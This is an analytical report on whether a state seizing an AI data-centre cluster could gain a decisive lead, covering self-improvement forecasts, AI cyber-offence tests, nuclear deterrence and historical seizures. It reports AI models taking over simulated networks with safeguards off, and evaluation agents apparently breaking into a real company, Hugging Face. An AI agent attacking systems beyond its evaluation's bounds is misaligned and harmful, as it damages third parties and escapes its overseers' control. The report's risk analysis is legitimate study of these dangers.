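None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes, and producing more code may not speed it up. Even if Claude did its quarter of the work instantly, the whole job would go only a third faster if people did the other three quarters at their old speed and the steps had to be done in sequence.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

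Most of a developer's research computing goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If a million AI researchers had to share enough chips for only a few hundred experiments, most would be waiting. On this view, adding AI researchers soon stops speeding up research, however clever they are.

The problem would be worse with a captured cluster, because the same 200,000 chips would have to run the AI researchers, run their experiments and train the next model. The government would also want some of the chips for military work.

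How much this matters depends on how well clever researchers can make up for missing experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this substitution in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-wrote with others, calls their findings inconclusive.

One experiment gives the sceptics some support. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but that their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars a run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. A state running a million agents might likewise find that they quickly make all the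 easy improvements and then get stuck. However, the experiment covered only one narrow task, and the agents' results came from a single run.

Another difficulty is that researchers have improved methods much more for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is the amount of training computation. Suppose that *T* is 10. Improving *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If AI really works like this, a state with a fixed cluster would reach a ceiling that its researchers could raise only by getting more chips.

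One fairly good reply is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their companies kept giving them more chips. Academic laboratories already look for methods that suit their small clusters. AI researchers on a fixed cluster would have strong reason to do the same, though nobody knows how much they would find.

AIs doing research might also learn to choose better experiments and so get more out of each chip. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls this skill *research taste* and expects it to drive any very fast acceleration. One of its forecasters adds that a developer with almost unlimited AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer chips.

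In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that they find no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, and that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". That seems right for a large developer that keeps buying chips, but the shortage of chips is a much more serious problem for a single captured cluster.

Even a loop that passes the threshold could stop early. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process AI can improve and half from one it can't. Eliminating the first half would double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. AI might also improve only narrowly, becoming excellent at tasks a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the messier work a government needs done.

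### How fast forecasters think it could go

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the acceleration into stages. An *automated coder* can replace all of a developer's programmers. A *superhuman AI researcher* also makes the developer's human researchers obsolete. At virtually all cognitive tasks, a *superintelligence* is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are ahead of the median professional.

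With forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 per cent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 per cent within three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30 and 60 per cent. He expects faster progress partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

Those odds assume that the developer's supply of chips keeps growing, so they are too high for a state with one cluster. The AI Futures Project also looks at a case that fits a seizure better, in which research taste improves but coding and chips do not once AI does all of the developer's AI research. In the median result, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations, and in 17 per cent each takes less than about 70 per cent as long as the one before.

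If the first doubling took three months (an invented figure), five doublings would take about 22 months in the median case, or about eight months if each doubling took 70 per cent as long as the one before.

The odds of reaching superintelligence within one or three years are measured from the arrival of the automated coder, and the doublings start later, when AI research is fully automated. A state that seized a model today would have to reach those stages first, and how long that would take is very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one setting in the AI Futures Model can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

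Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also start from the point when AI can do all AI research without people. They consider only progress from better software, with no additional chips, which makes their estimate unusually relevant to a captured cluster. They put the chance that AI would then make more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 per cent.

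An important input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate on interviews about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, and called the answers especially speculative. In a later online discussion, one of them agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic accelerations more likely. If the range widened in both directions, the acceleration would presumably also be more likely to stop early.

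In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish the software loop from two wider loops, in which AI also improves chip technology and expands chip production. The wider loops could improve AI further, but a state would need a chip industry to use them, and factories take years to build. In the first year or two, gains from a captured cluster would come almost entirely from better software.

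*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows most clearly how much these forecasts depend on guesses. Burtsev runs one model with five settings for how strongly AI speeds up its own development. The time from human-level AI to superintelligence is 72 years with no feedback, about 12 years with moderate feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. He chose the settings to show different kinds of behaviour and says that they are not forecasts. No measurement yet shows which setting is closest to reality.

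### One captured cluster

One of Barnett and Scher's open research questions is how long an actor with given starting assets would need to reach a given capability, but simple arithmetic gives a rough answer for a seizure.

Suppose that the state wants to gain 16 points, the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. It needs methods *A* = 11.7 times as efficient, since 6.5 × ln 11.7 = 16. If the loop has a constant strength *s* and the pace of research is proportional to the effort, the time in years is

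time = (*A*¹⁻ˢ − 1) / ((1 − *s*) × *g*)

where *g* is the starting pace. At today's pace, with efficiency tripling each year, *g* is ln 3 = 1.10. For a loop of strength 0.56, *A*¹⁻ˢ is 2.95, and the time is 1.95 / (0.44 × 1.10), or about four years. (When *s* is exactly 1, the time is ln *A* / *g*.)

| Strength of the loop | Starting at today's pace | Starting at ten times today's pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
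| 0 (better models do not help) | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.56 (the rough measurement) | 4 years | 5 months |
| 1 (the threshold) | 2 years | 3 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 5 months | 2 weeks |

The measurements by Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest a timescale of years. So does the AI Futures Model's median result without new chips, if we include the wait for AI to take over all AI research. Davidson and Houlden's estimate suggests months, but only for a state whose captured model can already do all AI research. A timescale of weeks would require both a very strong feedback loop and research that starts at many times today's pace.

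Even the left-hand column assumes a fast start. It begins at the current pace of leading developers, who have all their staff and chips. A government that had just driven the staff out would probably begin more slowly.

The table also leaves out the time needed to train each new model, which makes the shortest times hard to believe. The 72-day example run would take 145 days if half the chips were running experiments and AI researchers. In Burtsev's model, this delay limits the acceleration no matter how fast the research goes. If each gain in research ability leads to another twice as large in the next generation, the gains can double at most once per generation, or about every five months here. The state could get some improvements sooner through a few weeks of reinforcement learning, or within days by changing the software around the model.

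Isolation would also weaken the loop. In Burtsev's model, the loop's strength is proportional to the share of AI's research gains that survive testing and are built into the next AI system. If the state lost half of those gains because nobody left on the site could tell good results from bad, the loop would be half as strong. Laboratories also learn from each other. In one of his scenarios, three laboratories sustain an acceleration by sharing improvements, which none of them could do alone. They get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three that share little. The numbers are illustrative, but rivals who cooperated after a seizure would have an advantage that the seizing state lacked.

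The rivals' chips may matter even more. If efficiency triples in a year, models gain about 7 points. The computation used in the largest training runs has also grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds another 9 to 10 points. A state with a fixed cluster gets none of the gain from larger training runs, and with a loop of strength 0.56 it would gain only about 6 points in its first year. Rivals who started with an equally good model and improved at these rates would be at least 10 points ahead by then.

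*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters believe that once AI can do AI research, even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. It quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later generations. It is too early to say that this prediction was wrong, but in May 2026 the best open-weight models were still only about four months behind the leading models.

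A self-sustaining loop of AI-driven research would turn a given head start into a larger capability lead over time. But it would also help any rival that was ahead, and rivals with similar models could run the loop on more chips. The seizing state would have its best chance if it captured a model that no one else could run, or if its rivals had already shut down their own research.

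## Whether a more capable model would defeat a nuclear-armed rival

A better AI model would probably not let a state defeat a nuclear-armed rival within months of seizing an AI cluster. The state could start attacking the rival's computer networks within days, and AI models have recently become very good at that. But the rival can retaliate as long as a few of its nuclear weapons survive and somebody can order their use. To prevent this, the seizing state would most likely need large numbers of new sensors, interceptors or other weapons, which states have usually taken years to build. An attack on the rival's command systems might not require new hardware, but there is very little public evidence about whether it would work.

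### What AI models have done to computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes equipment of the kind that controls industrial machinery.

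Both networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. The models also were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI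 models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took just over five hours and that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

Zero Energy was still easier than a real target. It ran automatic protection software, but no security team was watching, and AISI had turned off one of the main Windows defences for technical reasons. A set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that the result wasn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure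 than many real ones.

AISI also cautions that it tested the models with their safeguards off. This caveat matters less in a seizure, because a state that controlled the weights and surrounding software could probably turn the safeguards off too.

The state would have plenty of computing power for such attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 a second. At the rate SemiAnalysis gives for DeepSeek-R1, a cluster of 200,000 B200 chips could process about 920 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 700,000 attacks at once. If the captured model needed ten times as much computation per token, the cluster could still run about 70,000, which is probably more than the number of worthwhile targets.

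Tests on real products suggest that many attacks would fail. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63 per cent of the easy tasks, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but at only 30 per cent of the tasks one level harder.

OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI was running the agents and still took a week to identify them, so a government under attack might take longer to work out whom to blame.

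None of this would defeat a defended state. A government depends on thousands of separate networks, its staff can disconnect and restore many of them, and its armed forces can fight while some are down. The Jakarta Post reports that attackers using AI recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but all three are still functioning.

Sceptics also point to the models on the market. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies release models with safeguards, and few of their customers are governments at war.

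A lead in hacking may not last long either. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's internal cyber tests. By July 2026 AISI was measuring smaller gaps, but it warned that open-weight models might take longer to match more recent advances. A rival with a similar model could also start finding and fixing its own weaknesses on the day of the seizure.

### Why most of a rival's weapons is not enough

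*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military dominance that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could subdue its adversaries in many ways, such as with much better drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only a "strategic monopoly" would be a decisive advantage, because it would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the state's mercy.

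Subnuclear dominance could still win a regional war or frighten a country without nuclear weapons into submission. Using it fully against a nuclear power would be risky, because a government whose electricity grid had just been destroyed might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions for superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. It must produce an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could match gradual gains with projects of their own. It must also undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman assume without argument that superintelligence would meet these conditions, and argue that a race to build it would then be extremely dangerous.

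The second condition is very hard to meet, because a country can deter an attacker that would win the war. Katzke and Futerman give the example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city.

Simple arithmetic shows how demanding it is. Suppose that a rival has 100 missile launchers with one warhead each. The attacker destroys each launcher before it fires with probability *d*, and missile defences stop each warhead that is launched with probability *m*. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one warhead arrives is

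1 − (1 − (1 − *d*) × (1 − *m*))¹⁰⁰

For example, if *d* is 0.99 and *m* is 0.8, each warhead has a 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 chance of arriving. The chance that at least one of the 100 arrives is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | At least one warhead arrives, no missile defence | At least one warhead arrives, defence stops 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
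| 95% | 99% | 63% |
| 99% | 63% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 2% |

An attacker without missile defence would almost certainly lose a city to retaliation, even if it destroyed 95 per cent of its rival's launchers.

The chances of stopping each warhead would not really be independent. One submarine carries many warheads, so missing one boat could mean missing dozens of them. But a single successful attack on the command system might stop all of the warheads. Leaders also differ in how much risk they will accept.

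A state would also have trouble knowing its odds. It can't rehearse against its rival's actual submarines and launchers, so its 99.9 per cent estimate would come largely from simulations. If the true figure were 95 per cent, its leaders would find out only after they had attacked.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and might pinpoint mobile launchers on land.

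AI could do some of the work inside the data centre. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, lists new methods of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems that might suit AI well, because proposed solutions are easy to check. If a new method worked on recordings from sensors the state already had, it might be useful within weeks.

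If tracking submarines required new sensors, someone would have to build them and put them in the sea. The US Navy tested its first long underwater listening array in 1952, opened its first shore station two years later, and took most of the decade to cover both American coasts. A state that seized an AI cluster would have to cover the waters where its rivals' submarines patrol, which might be an ocean away and full of hostile ships.

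Because submarines move, the state would have to keep following every boat at sea after finding it, and keep a weapon close to each, so that it could destroy them all at almost the same time. Uncrewed vehicles might do this more cheaply than submarines, but the state would need a great many of them, and they would have to work for months without breaking down or being noticed.

Launchers on land are easier to see from above but can hide under bridges, in tunnels or among ordinary lorries. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks with almost complete control of the air. A later study for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors are much better now, and AI could search far more images than people can. A state that already had enough satellites might therefore gain a lot from software alone.

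A state without enough satellites to track its rival's mobile missile launchers would have to launch more. SpaceX, which launches far more satellites than anyone else, put up the first large batch for its Starlink network in May 2019 and had more than 1,500 in orbit two years later. Few states could match that pace. The state would also need weapons that could reach a missile launcher before it drove away.

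### Disabling command systems

The state might stop orders from reaching the weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. In theory this is the fastest route, because it might need only software, and the models have improved quickly at taking over networks.

The tests are weak evidence of how models would perform against a nuclear command system. Zero Energy simulated a company's Windows network, and the models started inside it. A nuclear command system is likely to run partly on specialised equipment that the attacker has never seen and that isn't connected to the internet. Getting in might require a spy or a component altered before delivery, and either could take years to arrange. A state that had arranged this access before the seizure could move much faster.

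Governments also have ways to retaliate when communications fail. Each British missile submarine carries a safe holding a handwritten letter from the prime minister, with orders for the crew if the government no longer exists. Because the orders are on paper, a cyberattack cannot change them.

A state might also use a more capable model to deceive its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "fog of war machine" that would hide a state's intentions behind elaborate false information. The false information might delay the rival's decision to fire, but it could convince the rival that an attack had begun when none had.

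Generous and colleagues also worry about attacks that nobody can confidently trace, because deterrence works only if the attacker expects to be caught. After a seizure, though, the rest of the world would already have an obvious suspect.

We can't reliably estimate how long this route would take. It might take days if the state already had hidden access to the command systems, or years if it did not, and it might never work if those systems were secure enough.

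### Missile defence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AI could greatly improve missile defence through better sensors and targeting. He writes that if AI also caused an industrial boom, robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Amadori and colleagues quote him as a supporter of the dominance doctrine.

Better software could be ready long before the robot factories. A state might improve the aim of its existing interceptors in months, but the number of interceptors would still limit how many missiles it could stop. President Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, and the United States put its first ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles into silos in Alaska in 2004. By the end of 2017 it had 44, which could stop at most 44 warheads even if AI made every one hit.

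A thousand interceptors for each of a rival's 400 missiles would come to 400,000, about 9,000 times as many as the United States had. The American programme is not a perfect guide, because technical problems, treaty limits and changes of government slowed it, and because the United States designed its system to stop a handful of missiles from a small country. But a state defending against a large arsenal would still have to build at least hundreds of interceptors, along with radars, launch sites and the factories to supply them. Its rivals would see much of this work and could add warheads and decoys, or attack before the defences were ready.

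### New weapons

AI might also design weapons that nobody has thought of. Such "unknown unknowns" are one of the worries Hendrycks and colleagues list, and no one can say how long an unknown weapon would take to build.

A new way to cause mass destruction would not by itself give the state a decisive advantage. A nuclear-armed state can already destroy a rival's cities, but a nuclear-armed rival can retaliate. A new weapon would change this only if it prevented retaliation, for instance by destroying missiles faster than the rival can launch them.

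Drones are a more ordinary example, and factories can produce them quickly. Ukraine made a few thousand in 2022 and more than a million in 2024. A state with AI to design and control them might build a formidable force in a year or two and win battles with it. That would be subnuclear dominance, but such small drones can't reach a submarine in the middle of the Atlantic.

### How much time AI could save

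Generous and colleagues think AI could upset military planning by speeding up science. In a regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the hardest ones rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that pace, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match the AI system AlphaFold, which nearly solved the problem within a few years. In materials science, AI found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken researchers about 160 years at their previous rate of about 2,500 a year.

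These impressive results are computer predictions. Someone still has to produce the material, build something from it and test it. According to Generous and colleagues, construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and was due to finish in 2031. Getting a perfect design from AI in an afternoon would not have shortened that eleven-year construction schedule. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade.

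Peacetime schedules probably overstate how long a determined government would need in a crisis. The Manhattan Project built B Reactor in eleven months and tested a bomb less than four years after it began. AI might also help to plan factories, run robots and find faults. Even so, the government would have to shorten the peacetime schedules enormously to finish within a year.

Suppose a seizing state needs three years to field a new weapon, and its rivals start the same work four months later and go equally fast. By the earlier formula, the rivals will have about 89 per cent (1 − 4/36) as many weapons as the seizing state when it reaches its goal. To keep a decisive lead through those three years, the state would have to keep its discovery secret, work much faster than its rivals or stop them from building.

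Slow production also hurts the defender. Generous and colleagues warn that if science speeds up, the United States may be unable to modify its nuclear forces fast enough to stay ahead of new threats, or may find that no modification would fix a weakness discovered by AI. They suggest preparing many different weapons, including types that the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy, so that one discovery could not disable them all. A nuclear power could also send more submarines to sea and disperse its mobile launchers within days or weeks, though this would help less against a secret method of detection than against a build-up it could see.

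The times in the table are rough judgments for a state that starts with a working captured model and ordinary modern armed forces.

| Use of the model | What it needs outside the data centre | Time before it has much effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning and analysing intelligence | Staff and information the state already has | Days to weeks |
| Attacking ordinary networks | A way into each network | Days to weeks |
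| Improving existing weapons and sensors | Testing and installation | Weeks to months |
| Disabling nuclear command | Access to isolated systems | Days with hidden access, perhaps years without |
| Fielding a large drone force | Factories and trained units | One to three years |
| Tracking nearly all mobile launchers | Satellites and fast weapons | Several years |
| Tracking nearly all submarines | Ocean sensors and a weapon near each boat | Several years or more, if possible |
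| Stopping a large missile attack | Hundreds to thousands of interceptors | Perhaps a decade |

The first three rows could make a war much worse for the other side, but they would probably leave its nuclear weapons usable.

### Whether AI has a threshold like the first bomb

Horowitz and Kahn, two specialists in military technology, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is misleading. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI depends on how well it performs, as with aircraft carriers or engines. If they are right, a state that seizes an AI cluster may not gain a decisive advantage suddenly, and rivals with slightly worse models would be only slightly weaker.

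This argument is persuasive about today's AI, but steady technical progress can have a sudden strategic effect. In the example of 100 launchers without missile defence, raising the attacker's success rate against each launcher from 50 to 95 per cent hardly changes the outcome, because retaliation remains almost certain. Raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts the chance of retaliation from 63 to 10 per cent. A rival's deterrent might therefore survive years of AI progress and then fail quite quickly.

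The advantage from nuclear weapons also depended more on their number than the comparison suggests, so the planners of 1946 worried more about arsenals than about a first bomb.

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", and that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Amadori and colleagues also quote his claim that a lead of months in AI could be decisive if AI improved fast enough. These claims can both be true if AI goes from roughly human-level to far superior in a few months but then takes years to transform an army.

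Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept, but they accept that it might give its creator a lasting advantage. So they disagree with Aschenbrenner less about the models a state could capture now than about what those models might lead to. In the first weeks, a state that seized a cluster in 2026 would have a model that was very good at hacking and planning. Aschenbrenner's argument would apply only once the state had built superintelligence, and even he expects the military transformation to take years after that.

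## How long states have taken to respond to seizures

Governments have usually taken months to answer a seizure with force. The first attack came 95 days after Egypt took the Suez Canal, and 168 days after Iraq took Kuwait. Everyone knew about both seizures immediately, so diplomacy and troop movements took nearly all that time. Governments act faster on their own soil, where some have gained legal control of a company in a day, though working control can take much longer. A government that had its laws, staff and orders ready could probably take over an AI cluster at home within days, but an unprepared one might need months.

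### Suez, 1956

Suez is the closest precedent for a host state taking an internationally owned facility. On the evening of 26 July 1956, President Nasser announced that Egypt was nationalising the Suez Canal Company, whose owners were mainly British and French. His men occupied its offices that evening.

The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wanted to attack at once. According to Historical RFA's *Suez 1956*, a naval history, his advisers told him this was impossible because the forces were unprepared. Cyprus was also inadequate as a naval base, so the fleet had to use Malta, much further away. Planners first aimed to attack in early September, about six weeks after the seizure.

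Politics then added about eight weeks to the response. The Spectator's *Suez Chronology* (1959) records that the United States made Britain and France negotiate in August, and that the UN Security Council met on the dispute on 5 October. A week later there was agreement on six principles for a settlement, but Britain and France added a condition that blocked it. In late October the two governments secretly agreed with Israel that Israel would attack first, which it did on 29 October.

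General Charles Keightley, who commanded the British and French forces, wrote in a despatch published by The London Gazette (1957) that his commandos and tanks were at Malta, 936 miles from Port Said. The landing craft needed six days to make the trip at full speed. The government gave its order on 30 October, and part of the force sailed that night. The first troops came ashore on 6 November, a week after the order and 103 days after the seizure. The troops had used some of the earlier months to practise landings.

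The response still failed. Egypt sank ships in the canal, which stayed closed until April 1957, and pressure from the United States and the United Nations forced a ceasefire within a day of the landing. Egypt had also shown in September that it could keep ships moving after most foreign pilots left, which weakened the case for taking the canal back. Keightley's main conclusion in *Lessons from Suez* (1957) was that "world opinion is now an absolute principle of war".

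### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 was a conquest, so it resembles a host state's takeover less closely. The response had much wider support than the one at Suez, yet it took longer. The Security Council demanded withdrawal the same day and imposed sanctions four days later. American troops began arriving in Saudi Arabia within a week. But the air campaign did not start until 17 January 1991, and Iraqi forces held Kuwait until late February.

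The United States at first sent enough troops to defend Saudi Arabia, and announced only in November that it would send enough to attack. On 29 November the Security Council authorised force but gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait. The coalition deliberately chose this grace period, which accounts for 47 of the 168 days.

Iraq's secret plan to make a nuclear weapon from its reactor fuel called for finishing it about four weeks after the bombing of Iraq began. Other governments detected Iraq's open seizure of Kuwait immediately, but they did not learn until 1995 of the weapon plan, which might have made the seizure much harder to reverse.

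### Zaporizhzhia since 2022

Russian troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, on the night of 3–4 March 2022. Ukrainian staff kept it running under guard. That October the Russian government declared the plant its property and pressed the staff to work for Russia's state nuclear company.

The six reactors at the occupied Zaporizhia plant could supply 6,000 MW before the war, but they have generated no electricity since 11 September 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP temporarily lost external power, grid connection restored* (2026). Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's board in November 2026 that all six were in cold shutdown. Soldiers took the site in a night, but they could not secure the outside power lines it needs to run safely. The plant had ten of these lines before the war and now depends on one.

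That line failed again on 25 November. Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026) describes this as the 28th time in the war that the plant had to rely on diesel generators. The IAEA was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire for repairs. Earlier that month, a drone attack killed one of the plant's workers.

Inspectors needed six months to establish a permanent presence at the plant. According to the Kyiv Independent article *IAEA* by Fenbert (2023), IAEA teams have worked there in rotation since September 2022, but Russia was still denying them full access more than a year later. Outsiders knew who held the plant but could see much less of what happened inside it.

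Ukraine has not recovered the plant in more than four and a half years. An assault on the plant could cause a nuclear accident, and Ukraine would first have to defeat the army around it. An AI cluster is much easier to act against, because bombing one releases no radiation.

### Prepared strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The American bombers flew from Missouri to Iran in about 18 hours. That flight time suggests a government with the right aircraft could destroy a seized site the day after deciding to.

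The preparation took much longer. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that specialists had studied the buried enrichment plant at Fordow for more than 15 years, and that the heavy bombs were developed through that work. Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before Israel attacked.

Governments were also slow to decide to bomb Iran's enrichment plants. Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, and inspectors reported it within days, but other governments spent four years on negotiations, sanctions and sabotage before any of them did so. They had reasons to wait, since Iran had not built a weapon and an attack might have led to a wider war. A government facing a seized AI cluster could have the same reasons to wait, especially if the seizing state has nuclear weapons.

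### Attacks on data centres

In 2026 Iran showed how quickly a state already at war can attack data centres. The United States and Israel began a second bombing campaign on 28 February. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud sites and describes the attacks in the Emirates as very probably deliberate.

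Data centres are hard to hide, and their defences are better suited to stopping burglars than armies. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) lists AWS's guards, fences, cameras and alarms, none of which would stop a missile. The drones that hit AWS's data centres caused structural damage and cut power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026).

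Six months after the strikes, AWS had restored only five services in each country, and more than 130 in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. AI data centres tend to be far larger than these sites, which makes them easier to hit, according to the same article.

Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS said in September it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates, but that most customers had already moved elsewhere. A government with a spare copy of the weights could also move its work elsewhere.

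The strikes also show how little an attacker may know about its target. According to RUSI's analysis, it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites. States responding to a seizure would know which cluster to hit, but they might have to guess whether the seizing state had already moved its work to another one.

### Taking over a company at home

A counter-seizure doesn't require an army to cross a border, but it can still go badly wrong, as the Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia in 2025 shows. Nexperia, which is headquartered in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and electronics.

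The United States put Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia, on a trade blacklist in December 2024, then pressed the Dutch to have Nexperia's Chinese chief executive removed. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that the Dutch economics minister took final authority over Nexperia's decisions on 30 September 2025. He used an existing Cold War law, so he did not have to wait for parliament to pass one. In October, a Dutch court suspended the chief executive and put Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

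The Dutch had legal control in the Netherlands, but they did not control Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, China, which had handled about 70 per cent of the company's shipments. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that China blocked exports from the factory in October and that carmakers including Honda had to halt some production. Nexperia's headquarters accused the Chinese unit of ignoring instructions, and the unit complained that headquarters had stopped sending it silicon wafers. On 19 November, after 50 days, the Dutch minister suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill.

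The court's measures stayed in force, and the company remained split. In August 2026 the Chinese unit said it had reached mass production on larger wafers less than 11 months after the wafer cut-off (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in a Chinese state newspaper). In November the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia said that Wingtech now controlled the Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*). The court threatened Wingtech with fines of up to €300 million in total, but Wingtech argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Evertiq, 2026).

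A government that took over an AI cluster would have all the chips in its own country, which is a large advantage over the Dutch. But it could have a similar problem if the operator kept its administrators, software or encryption keys abroad.

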